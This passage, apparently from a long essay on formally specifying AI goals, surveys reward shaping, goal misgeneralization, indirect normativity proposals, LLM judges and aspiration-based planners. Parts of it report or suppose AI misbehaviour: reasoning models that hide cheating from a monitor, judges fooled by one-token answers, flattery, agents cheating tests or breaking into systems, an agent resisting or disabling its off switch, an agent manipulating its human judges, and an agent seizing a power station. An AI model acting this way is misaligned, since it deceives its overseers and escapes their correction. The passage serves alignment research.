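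The goal also doesn't cover anything that happens after the deadline, such as the relapse in the sixth year. The hospital could renew a robot's goal every day, but the robot would then have no reason to leave things in good order for the next day. A later deadline helps with this, but the agent then needs more experience. In the storeroom example, the number of presses required rises from about 16,000 for a deadline of 100 presses to 1.6 million for a deadline of 10,000.

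Leaving out the deadline can be worse. Kazemi and colleagues also study agents that earn an ordinary reward while satisfying a formal goal. In one of their examples, the agent earns its reward in one place but has to visit another again and again. It can make each gap between visits longer than the last, without limit, and still satisfy the goal exactly while losing no average reward in the long run. A robot with other work to do could treat □◇checked the same way. "Check the drip at least every ten minutes until the patient goes home" rules this out, and it has a finite horizon if the patient's stay has a maximum length. For goals like these, a deadline brings the formula closer to what people mean.

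### Rewards that come only at the end

A goal with a finite horizon can still take very long to learn. Suppose the robot has to choose correctly among four corridors at each of 15 junctions and receives a reward only if it reaches the goal, which researchers call a sparse reward. A robot that chooses at random will succeed about once in a billion attempts (4^15), and every failed attempt earns zero reward, however close the robot came.

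AlphaGo also received its reward only at the end of each game, but it learned by playing against versions of itself. One side wins every game, so wins and losses were both common from the start. A hospital has no similar guarantee that half of its experimental treatments will succeed.

#### Intermediate rewards that preserve the goal

Designers often add intermediate rewards, called shaping, and careless shaping can replace the goal. Suppose a robot earns 10 for delivering a parcel to a counter 20 steps away, γ is 0.99, and the designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the counter. Delivering the parcel earns the robot about 26 in discounted reward. Stepping forward and back forever earns it a bonus every second step, worth about 50 in discounted reward, so the best policy never delivers the parcel.

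Andrew Ng and colleagues solved this problem in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If Φ is zero wherever a task can end, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy receives the same total, so the best policy stays the best. With the potential set to minus the distance from the counter, and without discounting, a step forward earns 1 and a step back costs 1. Walking back and forth then earns nothing.

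Ng and colleagues also showed that any transition bonus that isn't potential-based changes the best policy in some environment. A similar rule applies to average rewards, where the potentials cancel over time. If its bonus came from a potential, an agent therefore couldn't gain by lingering at an intermediate goal, such as keeping appointments.

Shaping also has limits, since it preserves any mistakes in the original goal. Its guarantee covers only the best policy, and a misleading potential can slow down an agent that is still learning. The ideal potential is the highest expected reward obtainable from each state. It would let the agent choose well by looking one step ahead, but a designer who knew these values for every state would not need to train the agent.

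In Kazemi and colleagues' method, part of the shaping comes from the formal goal. When the reward machine reaches a memory state from which success is impossible, the program immediately resets the machine and applies the usual penalty. This reduces the time the agent wastes on hopeless attempts without changing its best policies.

#### How experts write rewards by hand

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) describe how experts commonly design rewards in practice. The true measure of success is sparse, perhaps 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so experts try denser rewards until the agent learns quickly and does well on the true measure. Booth and colleagues studied this practice first through computational experiments with different learning algorithms and settings, then by observing experts design rewards under controlled conditions.

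In both parts they found overfitting, which here means that a reward function worked well with the algorithm its designer had used but less well with others. They also found that experts tended to judge each state and action separately, by how good it seemed relative to the others. This habit can produce a reward function for the wrong task, because a reinforcement learning agent maximizes the sum of its rewards. For example, a designer might give 1 for delivering a parcel, which ends the task, and 0.5 for each step spent standing next to the counter with it. Each number looks sensible, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a robot that stands there forever collects a total of 50.

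The study predates the reward methods of the past two years, and it can't show how often professional teams make these mistakes. But it gives a reason to derive rewards from a formal goal by a method with a proof, as Kazemi and colleagues do. Such a proof applies only to environments that meet its assumptions, and experts usually resort to trial and error in more complicated ones.

### When the agent learns a different goal

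A planner can rarely search far enough ahead to determine whether a plan achieves its goal, so it relies on a value function, as MuZero does. The goal influences this function only through training. If a plan is unlike anything in the training data, the value function's estimate may be badly wrong. A later reward can correct the estimate, but only after the agent has carried out the plan, which may be impossible to undo.

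An agent may skilfully pursue the wrong goal even if every reward it received was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In a classic 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not have learned from the rewards which one was intended.

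In the same year, Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, alongside an expert that knew the order. The agent learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, despite receiving negative rewards.

#### Training on the worst case

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces part of the problem to judging agents by their average performance. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 999 of every 1,000 training levels. An agent that always runs to that end succeeds 99.9% of the time, so training that stops once the average is within 1% of the best can easily stop with this agent.

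The alternative is to minimize the maximum regret. Regret is how far the agent's expected reward in a level falls short of the most any policy could get there. The agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 in the unusual level, however rare that level is, so training by this standard would rule it out. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when an agent approximately maximizes its average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes its maximum regret.

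In its experiments with procedurally generated gridworlds, agents trained on randomly chosen levels showed goal misgeneralization. Existing methods that look for high-regret levels were more robust, although they didn't always find a policy with the lowest maximum regret.

This result is more than a warning, but it assumes that the program can generate the unusual level and that the reward there is correct. Hospital staff can simulate the ways they have thought of to fool a scanner, but a capable planner may find others.

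*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict what an agent will pursue in new environments from how it was trained. It compares agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those used in training. It focuses on agents trained on several goals in succession, and notes that researchers know little about the effect of such sequences. Prediction would be useful even if researchers could not correct unintended goals, since a hospital, for example, could reject a training procedure before using the resulting agent on patients.

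#### Why simplicity and speed don't settle it

The essay *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* considers trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Its main complaint is that no theory connects this internal objective to the one used in training. Some models that training could produce pursue a different objective and still score well, perhaps until deployment. A powerful training process selects for high scores, so it may select one of these models.

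A preference for simple models may not exclude those with a hidden objective. A model that predicts a world full of people already has to represent goals and plans, so it may need little extra complexity to have a goal of its own. A preference for fast models doesn't clearly help either, because if a harmful action depends on a long calculation, a model that runs for months can do a little of it at each step.

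The essay also discusses keeping, say, 100 models that all fit the training data and letting the system act only when they agree. Otherwise it asks for more feedback. In CoinRun, some models might reward reaching the coin and others reaching the right-hand end, so they would disagree as soon as the coin moved. Designers don't need to know which model is right. If at least one is, the others can stop the system from acting but can't make it do anything wrong. The method fails if all 100 models share a mistake, which is likely when nothing in the training data contradicts it.

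### Putting the definition into the planner

Designers might avoid some of these problems by giving the goal directly to the planner. Some researchers propose finding the part of a trained network that searches for plans and the concept that people want it to aim at, then connecting the two. The network would get its knowledge and planning ability from training but its goal from people. Designers would still need a correct definition of the goal and a way to find the definition's terms in the network's world model.

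Rohin Shah and others object that much of a planner's ability may be specific to its goal. AlphaGo's programmers wrote its search by hand, so they could make it aim to lose by changing one line of code. But the policy network would still suggest moves that strong players make to win, and the value network would still predict the result of games in which both sides try to win. The altered program would probably lose more often, but it wouldn't be an expert at losing without new training.

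The objection is stronger for a neural network with limited computing power. It can't compare 10^100 plans and might compare only ten, or a million. Which plan it chooses then depends mostly on the process that proposes them, and training may have adapted that process to the old goal. If none of the proposed plans achieves the new goal, changing how the planner scores them won't help.

Defenders reply that a planner can gain a lot by choosing among candidate plans if it can evaluate them. If plan quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 random plans is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. They also argue that many heuristics depend more on the environment than on the goal. In a maze, a program can ignore the walls and use straight-line distance as a guide to any destination, so a new destination requires no training. People switch between goals too, as when an office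 manager finds beds for 13 guests at two days' notice and then organizes a shipment of books.

Humans show that flexible planning is possible, but not that it happens in a separate part that someone could redirect. They also do much of their work by habit. Nobody knows whether future agents will have such a part. If a network constantly generates smaller goals, designers would have to replace the overall goal without disturbing the rest of the process. The method also depends on very good tools for reading networks, whereas other approaches to oversight can make some use of imperfect ones.

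Even with a suitable network, the planner can't apply "no sign of disease five years after treatment" to a plan until it has predicted five years ahead. If each day's prediction is right with probability 99.9%, independently, the chance that all 1,826 days are right is about 16%. Most of those errors may not matter, but the planner's search will favour plans that the errors make look better than they are. The planner could instead stop predicting early and estimate the rest, but that would reintroduce a learned value function. Direct placement is therefore most promising for short tasks in environments that the model predicts well.

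### Reward function design

In December 2025, Steven Byrnes argued in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. By his estimate, a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximize it. A tiny change to the reward can produce a completely different agent. If developers train AlphaZero from scratch and reward it for losing at the board game Reversi instead of winning, it becomes an expert at, in effect, a different game.

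Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. A reward function can apply the penalty only when something detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Even with a perfect definition of lying, an honest agent and a careful liar can receive the same rewards.

He looks to the human brain for a solution. On his account, the brain also has a reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and it leads at least some people to care about others. If neuroscientists could explain how it does this, AI researchers might be able to design rewards with a similar effect. One of his hypotheses is that the brain's rewards depend partly on thoughts. For example, a person can feel bad about a friend suffering far away, without seeing it and without anyone watching. A comparable reward for an AI would have to depend on the contents of the agent's internal model,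 so designers would again need to find the relevant concepts there.

Byrnes has also pointed out that learning the reward function too accurately can be harmful. If the reward contains errors, an agent whose values match it closely will exploit them. Designers could reduce this specification gaming by stopping updates to the agent's values earlier, but its goals would then depend more on what it happened to experience first, which might increase goal misgeneralization.

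Byrnes writes in the essay that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. Readers disputed this comparison. One replied that the person brings years of everyday experience and an evolved visual system, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. Better rewards probably explain little of the difference, which weakens the driving example. But the case for studying rewards doesn't depend on it, because Byrnes is mainly concerned with what an agent will want, not how fast it learns.

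Another reader asked whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all. Byrnes acknowledged that neuroscientists disagree and that the answer depends on how broadly one defines the term. If the brain works very differently, its solution may not transfer to AI. He accepts that a suitable reward function may not exist and thinks that would be worth finding out too.

He thinks this problem is different from aligning today's language models, and much harder. One commenter thought the two had more in common, because developers also train language models with rewards, often by having another model judge answers against written principles. The commenter saw little research comparing the effects of different reward functions on these models. Such experiments would be possible now. The difference between lying and getting caught lying also applies when the judge is a model.

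## Defining the goal by reference to human judgement

The hospital could tell its planner to bring about whatever the patient and the doctors would approve if they understood the consequences, without having to describe a cure. This is an indirect specification, which defines the goal by reference to what some process of human judgement would approve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the example of a goal defined by what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions.

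If the judgement comes from a real person answering the agent's questions, the agent has a reason to influence the answers. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that it could choose whom to ask, wait until people are tired, or ask leading questions. It could also exploit inconsistencies in people's judgements. For example, people tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it, although the two cases are formally similar. An agent that has to generalize from simple examples could present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

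Formal proposals therefore refer to what a person would say in a situation that the agent can't reach.

### A person with an unlimited computer

Paul Christiano published the first detailed proposal of this kind in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He claims that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that is "not terrible", meaning that it doesn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursues it without restrictions. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

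His post *Formalizing value extrapolation* gives the basic idea. The designer takes an emulation of a human, puts it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts whatever values it eventually decides on. The definition has three parts:

- H is a mathematical model of one person's brain. Researchers record the brain's activity, and H is the model that an exhaustive search would find to explain the recordings.
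- T is an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory, which H can use. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is enough to define it exactly.
- U is the number between 0 and 1 that H and T produce when H has finished thinking.

The AI takes the action with the highest expected U. It only has to estimate what H and T would produce, so nobody has to run them.

The AI's choice can affect U through simulation, even though U takes no description of the world as input. H can use the unlimited computer to simulate worlds like ours, including the AI and its choice, and then base the number on how well things turn out.

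The proposal assumes that H matches the person's judgement, that H stays sane and keeps its values while it thinks, and that the AI can estimate U well enough to act on it.

### QACI: a question placed in the past

Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) needs only a way to locate data on a computer, whereas Christiano's proposal needs a mathematical model of a brain. In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake describes QACI as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.

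A computer generates a very large file of random data, called the question. A person looks at the file and has about a week to store an answer. The real file contains nothing to answer, but the AI's goal depends on what the person would have stored if the file had contained a real request, such as "please return a good scoring function over actions". The AI can't influence the week because it is started only after the week is over.

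Leake and Persson turn this into mathematics in six steps:

1. Define a set of possible universes, with a probability for each starting state and a rule for how it develops.
2. Locate the question in a world state ω. A program f splits ω into the question q and a remainder τ, which contains everything else.
3. Replace the question. A program g combines a new question q′ with the same remainder τ to produce an altered world state ω′. Applying f to ω′ has to return q′.
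4. Look for the answer in the futures of ω′, using programs of the same kind.
5. Read the answer as a mathematical expression for a function s, which gives each possible action a score.
6. Average these functions over all hypotheses h about which universe this is and where the files are: Score(a) = Σₕ P(h) sₕ(a). The AI looks for the action with the highest score.

As a toy example, suppose the world state is 10110100 and its first three digits are the question. Then f returns q = 101 and τ = 10100. To replace the question with 010, g joins 010 to τ and returns 01010100. In a real universe, f would have to extract the contents of a computer's memory from a complete physical description of the world.

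Many pairs of programs could do this. A pair gets more weight if it is simple and fast, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the original. Without the last condition, g might replace the person along with the file.

The question has to be large and random because f could otherwise store a copy of it and appear to find it in any world. Storing a random one-gigabyte file would make f about 8 billion bits longer. If each extra bit halves a program's weight, as in AIXI, such a program has almost no weight.

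#### Thinking for longer than a week

A week is too short for anyone to work out how to score an AI's actions. But the person's answer may be an expression that passes another question to QACI, for example one containing notes on the progress so far. A hypothetical copy of the person then starts a new week with these notes. The chain of weeks can be as long as necessary, because the AI only reasons about it.

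A long chain is fragile. If each week has a 0.1% chance of failing, perhaps because the person has an accident, a chain of 10,000 weeks has only about a 0.005% chance of succeeding. Leake suggests asking many copies at each stage, so that later copies can ignore a garbled answer. With three copies per week and independent failures, the chance that every stage has at least one good answer rises to about 99.999%. The extra copies don't help if all three make the same mistake.

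#### What the mathematics leaves open

Leake and Persson define some parts of QACI by formulas. For others they only assume that a function with the right properties exists.

| Part | What they have written down | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The possible universes | A sketch based on a universal quantum computer | Leake isn't very confident in the sketch |
| Locating and replacing data | A formula for weighting the programs f and g | Whether it selects the intended file in our world |
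| Recognizing the answer | The answer carries a signature, which people can compute but the AI can't | A function with these properties |
| The hypothetical week | A formula for the answers that follow a new question | What happens if somebody launches a dangerous AI during that week |
| Combining the scores | A simple average | Whether a bargaining rule would resist threats better |
| The AI | Its input is the scoring function and its output is one action | How to build it, and how to stop it affecting the world in any other way |

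An earlier version of QACI was meant to return a utility function over worlds. Leake and Persson see no clear advantage in that and now score actions directly. The AI returns one action, such as a command for a computer to execute, and then stops. Leake expects this action to build and launch a better AI.

### PreDCA: inferring goals from behaviour

In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the AI looks for agents that had a large causal influence on its own existence (detection), picks out the human user among them (classification), and then infers and maximizes that user's utility function (assistance). None of these steps involves asking a person a question.

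This requires a formal definition of an agent with a goal. Kosoy compares a program's behaviour with random behaviour. For a utility function U, let p(U) be the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well by U as the program does. The program's intelligence with respect to U is −log₂ p(U). The probability that U is the program's goal is proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / p(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U. A goal is therefore likely if it is simple and the program achieves it unusually well.

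Suppose the program is a doctor. The goal "keep patients alive" takes 30 bits to describe, and only one random policy in a million does as well at it as the doctor. The goal "press many keys" takes 20 bits, and one policy in a hundred does as well. The first goal's extra 10 bits divide its weight by 1,024, but the doctor's success at it is 10,000 times rarer, which multiplies its weight by 10,000, so it is about ten times as likely as the second.

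Classification needs criteria that exclude other influences on the AI, such as evolution or a fly near the computer. Leake writes that she isn't entirely sure what mathematics would achieve all this. Inferring the goal is also hard when people fall short of their own standards. For example, a doctor who often forgets to wash their hands may look like one who doesn't care about infection.

### Finding the right person

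In all three proposals, something other than the intended person may satisfy the formal definition. Christiano (2011) had already raised this problem in *Hazards for formal specifications* for definitions that rely on simplicity. The simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might describe a whole universe containing that person. If a powerful agent in some universe simulates the person, it could change the simulated surroundings and so control the answer.

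Leake distinguishes two kinds of error in QACI. In a naive error, the programs pick out irrelevant data. She hopes such errors behave like noise and the correct answers outweigh them in the average. In an adversarial error, another superintelligence has planted copies of the question or the answer. These errors don't cancel out, because they all favour what that superintelligence wants.

QACI has some defences. It looks for the match closest in time, so that a later AI can't simply fill the future with false answers. It also requires the question to lie between two other large files, which might include a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's own code. But Leake lists as an open question whether an alien superintelligence could forge any file that people might choose.

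QACI avoids some of the difficulty of ontology identification because its definition refers to exact strings of bits instead of diamonds or health. However, it requires a mathematical description of possible universes that includes our own.

### Would different people reach the same answer?

Even if the mathematics picks out the right person, that person's conclusions might depend on details of the set-up. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) argues that every simplification in Christiano's model of a brain is a hidden decision about ethics. Hunger, for example, makes people less charitable, which is a reason to leave it out, but knowing what hunger is like also helps people sympathize with others. The essay also points out that designers have to decide whose brain to use and how long to let it think, and that people have better intuitions about right and wrong than about these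 choices.

Commenters on Christiano's post raised further problems. A person who spends a century alone with a moral question might become resentful or ill. Christiano replied that H would have an unlimited computer and could start by creating pleasant surroundings and a community to work with. But the computer would also offer endless distractions, and early choices about the surroundings could influence everything that follows. Christiano expected that discovering he was in a hypothetical situation would change his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people. If people's values are largely selfish, H might also direct the AI to benefit H instead of anyone in the real world.

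One reason for optimism, according to the essay, is that the best view might stand out so clearly that almost anyone would find it, given enough time. But this isn't certain enough to risk the future on. If people don't converge, the definition still gives a precise answer, but the answer depends on whom the designers chose. The essay's preferred approach is to seek a consensus among many people, as in Yudkowsky's proposal, though somebody then has to choose a rule for combining their views.

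Leake replies that a reasonable person would ask for a world in which people can go on reflecting and choose their own values, rather than impose their present tastes. This leaves many moral questions open, which is an advantage over a direct definition. In the discussion of *25 min talk on MetaEthical AI with questions from Stuart*, a commenter similarly liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of ethics. But the commenter worried that people's moral views depend heavily on their environment and the status games they play, and that some people may want to protect their views from any further reflection. An indirect definition also still makes some moral assumptions, since expressing the result as a number to maximize assumes that outcomes can be ranked on a single scale.

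### A goal that nobody can calculate

No computer could run Christiano's H and T or simulate all the universes in QACI, but the definitions can still be useful. Nobody could count the primes below 2^(2^100) one by one either, yet a theorem shows that about one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers up to that limit is prime. Similarly, an AI could conclude that H would condemn torture without simulating H.

One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the AI could always do this. Suppose the designers replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data, and define H by a process that starts by recovering the recordings through exhaustive search. The definition still picks out the same H, and people can still predict that it would condemn torture, but the AI can't work this out from the definition because it can't reverse the hash. The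 real recordings might be almost as hard to interpret for an AI with limited computing power. The reply was that the AI could use people's models of one another, or ask them. The commenter didn't see what it could ask, since nobody has a formal definition of "torture" to use in the question.

This matters most while the AI is still learning. Suppose it expects U to be 0.5 if it behaves normally. Seizing a power station would help it compute U sooner and raise U to 0.6, but U would be 0 if H would object. If the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that H would object, seizing the station has an expected U of 0.48, so it leaves the station alone. If it thinks the chance is 10%, the expected U is 0.54, so it seizes the station. So even a correct definition protects people only if the AI's early guesses about human judgement are good enough.

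No known agent could take such a goal as input. Reinforcement learning needs a reward during training, and nobody can calculate U or Score(a) to provide one. Designers would need a planner that accepts a written definition and reasons about it. Leake assumes that such an AI is possible but avoids publishing ideas for building it, because she considers them dangerous. A commenter on her dialogue objected that the AI might have to be strongly superintelligent before the plan worked at all, and preferred designs whose abilities people can increase gradually.

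These programmes have had little visible effect on how developers build AI. Leake founded Orthogonal, a research organization, to pursue this kind of work. Its founding statement, *Orthogonal: a new agent foundations alignment organization*, describes its research as the work that other AI organizations would be allowing time for if they restrained their systems. Kosoy later developed PreDCA under the name "physicalist superimitation". Christiano's ARC turned to finding concepts inside trained models, as in its work on gliders. As of October 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has closed the main gaps in QACI or PreDCA, or built an agent that accepts either as its goal.

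### A language model as the judge

A language model can give a judgement now, without a hypothetical century of reflection. The designer could define

Acceptable(w) = 1 if the model, given a description of outcome w, answers that people would approve of it, and 0 otherwise.

This would have helped the user of Yudkowsky's outcome pump. A current model would reject the explosion and the fall from the window even if nobody had listed them. It could probably also give a sensible answer about the family dog.

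Researchers at Yudkowsky's institute had seen a major difficulty in obtaining an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a person can. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 already came close to being such a function, so this part of the problem had turned out easier than expected. He didn't claim that this solves AI alignment as a whole.

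Yudkowsky and others replied that the difficulty is making an AI act on human values, not making it understand them. Barnett had anticipated this reply. He argued that designers can use the model's judgement as a target for another system, which they couldn't do with knowledge hidden inside an agent.

Both sides are partly right because they address different questions. A language model can partly specify the goal, but training an agent on the model's judgements doesn't ensure that the agent will pursue what those judgements were meant to measure. The agent trained in CoinRun received correct rewards and still learned to run to the right-hand end of the level.

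The judge also sees only a description of the outcome. If the planner writes the description, it can leave out the patient's lost memory. If another program extracts the description from the planner's world model, that program needs a solution to ontology identification.

### What optimization does to a judge

Like scans and tests, a learned judge can fail under optimization, even with complete descriptions. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to represent people's true preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on its ratings and then optimized answers against the proxies.

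In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best. As n grows, the proxy's score keeps rising, but the gold score rises at first and then falls. Gao and colleagues found that the change in the gold score roughly follows

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Here d measures how far the selected answers are from typical ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2. The two largest values of n are far outside the range they tested.

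| Answers to choose from, n | d | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4 | +1.0 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | +1.25 |
| 1 billion | 4.4 | +0.5 |
| 1 trillion | 5.2 | −0.2 |

Choosing the best of 16 answers gave most of the possible benefit. Searching through more than about 1,400 made the result worse, until it was eventually worse than an answer picked at random. Larger proxies did better but showed the same pattern.

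More capable judges have also failed in training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that decide whether to reward an answer by comparing it with a correct reference answer. The judges often accepted answers that contained no solution, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". In one training run, the agent learned to give such answers instead of solving the problems. Zhao and colleagues then trained a judge on such empty answers, which made it much more robust, though this repair covers only the tricks they knew about.

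In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to read another's written reasoning and detect plans to cheat on programming tasks. The monitor worked well when it was used only to observe. When they made its verdict part of the reward, a small amount of training improved the agent's behaviour. With more training, the agent still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer showed that it intended to, so the monitor missed cheating it would previously have caught.

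Human approval has the same weakness. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its model GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests before release.

Language models may still be useful as judges despite these results. A hospital could ask one to reject obviously bad plans from a short list, where there are few chances for its errors to be exploited. But a planner that searches billions of plans for the highest score would be likely to find some that the model rates too highly. Christiano's definition avoids this particular problem because H could take as long as it needs to detect a trick, but the hospital has no such judge.

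### Are values impossible to formalize?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the whole search for a complete utility function is mistaken. He gives three main reasons:

1. People judge outcomes by an open-ended list of criteria, and nobody can say exactly how to measure or weigh them. Someone who buys a product may consider its price, safety, beauty, sustainability and much else.
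2. Many values are implicit. People rely on them without noticing and so can't write them down.
3. In the real world, so many variables interact that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves in each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences.

He concludes that a mathematically complete utility function is "fundamentally impossible" to specify. In his view, language models avoid the problem because they learn human values from text and evaluate only plausible next steps rather than searching every possibility.

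The third reason doesn't support this conclusion. A definition can apply to outcomes that nobody has evaluated, as BlackWins does. AlphaGo could pursue that goal because its networks narrowed the search. Heylighen accepts that such shortcuts work in particular fields but doubts that they generalize. This is an objection to building a general planner, and it would apply even with a perfect utility function.

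The first two reasons are stronger, and they are consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that no short wish is safe. They show that people can't write their values down by hand. But a trained network with fixed weights is also a mathematical function, although it is far too long for anyone to read. If language models have absorbed human values as well as Heylighen believes they have, a formal object that represents those values, at least roughly, already exists.

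He might answer that these values are inconsistent and vary with context, so no single utility function can represent them. His example is a person who eats without restraint when hungry and remembers their diet when less hungry. A utility function over histories can handle this case, because the history includes how hungry the person is. It can't represent circular preferences within the same context. A designer would have to resolve those first, and people might disagree about how.

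Heylighen's confidence in language models also depends on how developers train them. He argues that a model will practically never continue a text with an unethical plan, because the texts it learned from condemn such plans. This is a reasonable account of a model that only predicts text, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning on results. Human authors generally condemn cheating and break-ins, yet GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's tests and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

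He is more persuasive about the danger of maximizing one quantity. He cites the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who held that achieving a goal means keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Heylighen uses this as an argument against utility functions, but it is easy to write as a goal predicate:

l₁ ≤ x₁ ≤ u₁ and l₂ ≤ x₂ ≤ u₂ and … and lₙ ≤ xₙ ≤ uₙ.

For a patient, the variables might include blood pressure, temperature and memory. The hospital would still have to choose the variables and their limits, but once every variable is within its limits, a planner gains nothing by changing any of the variables further.

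## Limited goals, safety constraints and verified models

A planner that has to keep a patient's blood pressure between two limits has nothing more to gain once it succeeds. But it can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may always find more to do to make sure. Designers who want to rely less on the goal's definition have to deal with this problem first.

### Filling a cauldron

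Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses an example from *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom won't stop. Suppose Mickey instead programs the broom to look for actions with the highest expected score, where an outcome scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't.

The broom gets no reward for extra water itself, but the cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly more water than the broom thinks. Even if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become surer. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each further precaution halves the remaining doubt.

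| Precautions taken | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from the next precaution, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 5 | 99.997% | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 99.9999% | 0.00005 |
| 20 | 99.9999999% | 0.00000005 |

The gain never reaches zero, so the broom never has a reason to stop. Soares calls this kind of goal open-ended, although the task looks small. The formula doesn't express Mickey's wish that the broom not try too hard.

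Mickey could penalize the broom's effort by subtracting 0.00001 from the score for each bucket. If every precaution takes one bucket, the broom stops after six, because the seventh would add only 0.000008, less than the penalty. But damming the neighbours' stream to secure the water supply uses no buckets, so the broom would still do it. Mickey would have to add a penalty for harming each thing he cares about, so he would again need the list that a small goal was supposed to make unnecessary.

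He could also tell the broom to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. This removes the pressure to do more, but it doesn't rule out the dam, which also meets that threshold. Soares adds that a system with a limited overall goal may contain parts that maximize something else, such as memory efficiency.

An off switch doesn't easily solve the problem either. Suppose Mickey adds a button and changes the program so that, once he presses it, the broom scores 1 for suspending itself and 0 otherwise. If the broom expects 0.999 from filling the cauldron and 1 from suspension, it has a reason to make Mickey press the button, but if suspension is the harder task, it has a reason to stop him. Mickey could adjust the scores so that the broom always expects the same score whether or not he presses the button. Soares explains that the broom then behaves as if nobody will press it, so it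 would readily approve a software update that deletes the button's code. In 2017 he knew of no method that let people switch an agent's goals, gave the agent no reason to interfere, and made it keep the switch working.

### Aiming for a target instead of a maximum

SatisfIA, a volunteer project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs planners that aim to meet a target instead of maximizing a score for the world. The designer sets this target, called an aspiration, such as "bring home 2.5 apples on average".

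The planner uses a world model in the form of a finite MDP in which no state can recur, so every task ends. Each step adds an amount δ to a running total. The planner first works backwards from the end of the task to find the highest expected total it could still achieve from each state s:

V_max(s) = maxₐ Q_max(s, a), where Q_max(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [δ(s, a, s′) + V_max(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and V_max is 0 when the task is over. Replacing every maximum with a minimum gives V_min and Q_min. The range from V_min(s) to V_max(s) is the state's feasibility interval, and each action has one too.

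Assuming the model is correct, some policy achieves an expected total of exactly E if and only if E lies in the feasibility interval of the starting state. By definition, no policy has an expected total outside the interval. To achieve a value inside it, the planner can toss a suitably weighted coin at the start and follow either the maximizing or the minimizing policy, depending on the result.

This proves that the target is achievable, but the coin toss would be a terrible way to achieve it. A planner that had to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The project's basic algorithm avoids such extremes where it can. In a state with aspiration E, it works as follows:

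1. For each action a, it sets E(a) to the value in the action's interval that is closest to E.
2. It picks an action a₋ with E(a₋) ≤ E and an action a₊ with E(a₊) ≥ E.
3. It takes a₊ with probability p = (E − E(a₋)) / (E(a₊) − E(a₋)), and otherwise a₋. If both values equal E, either action will do.
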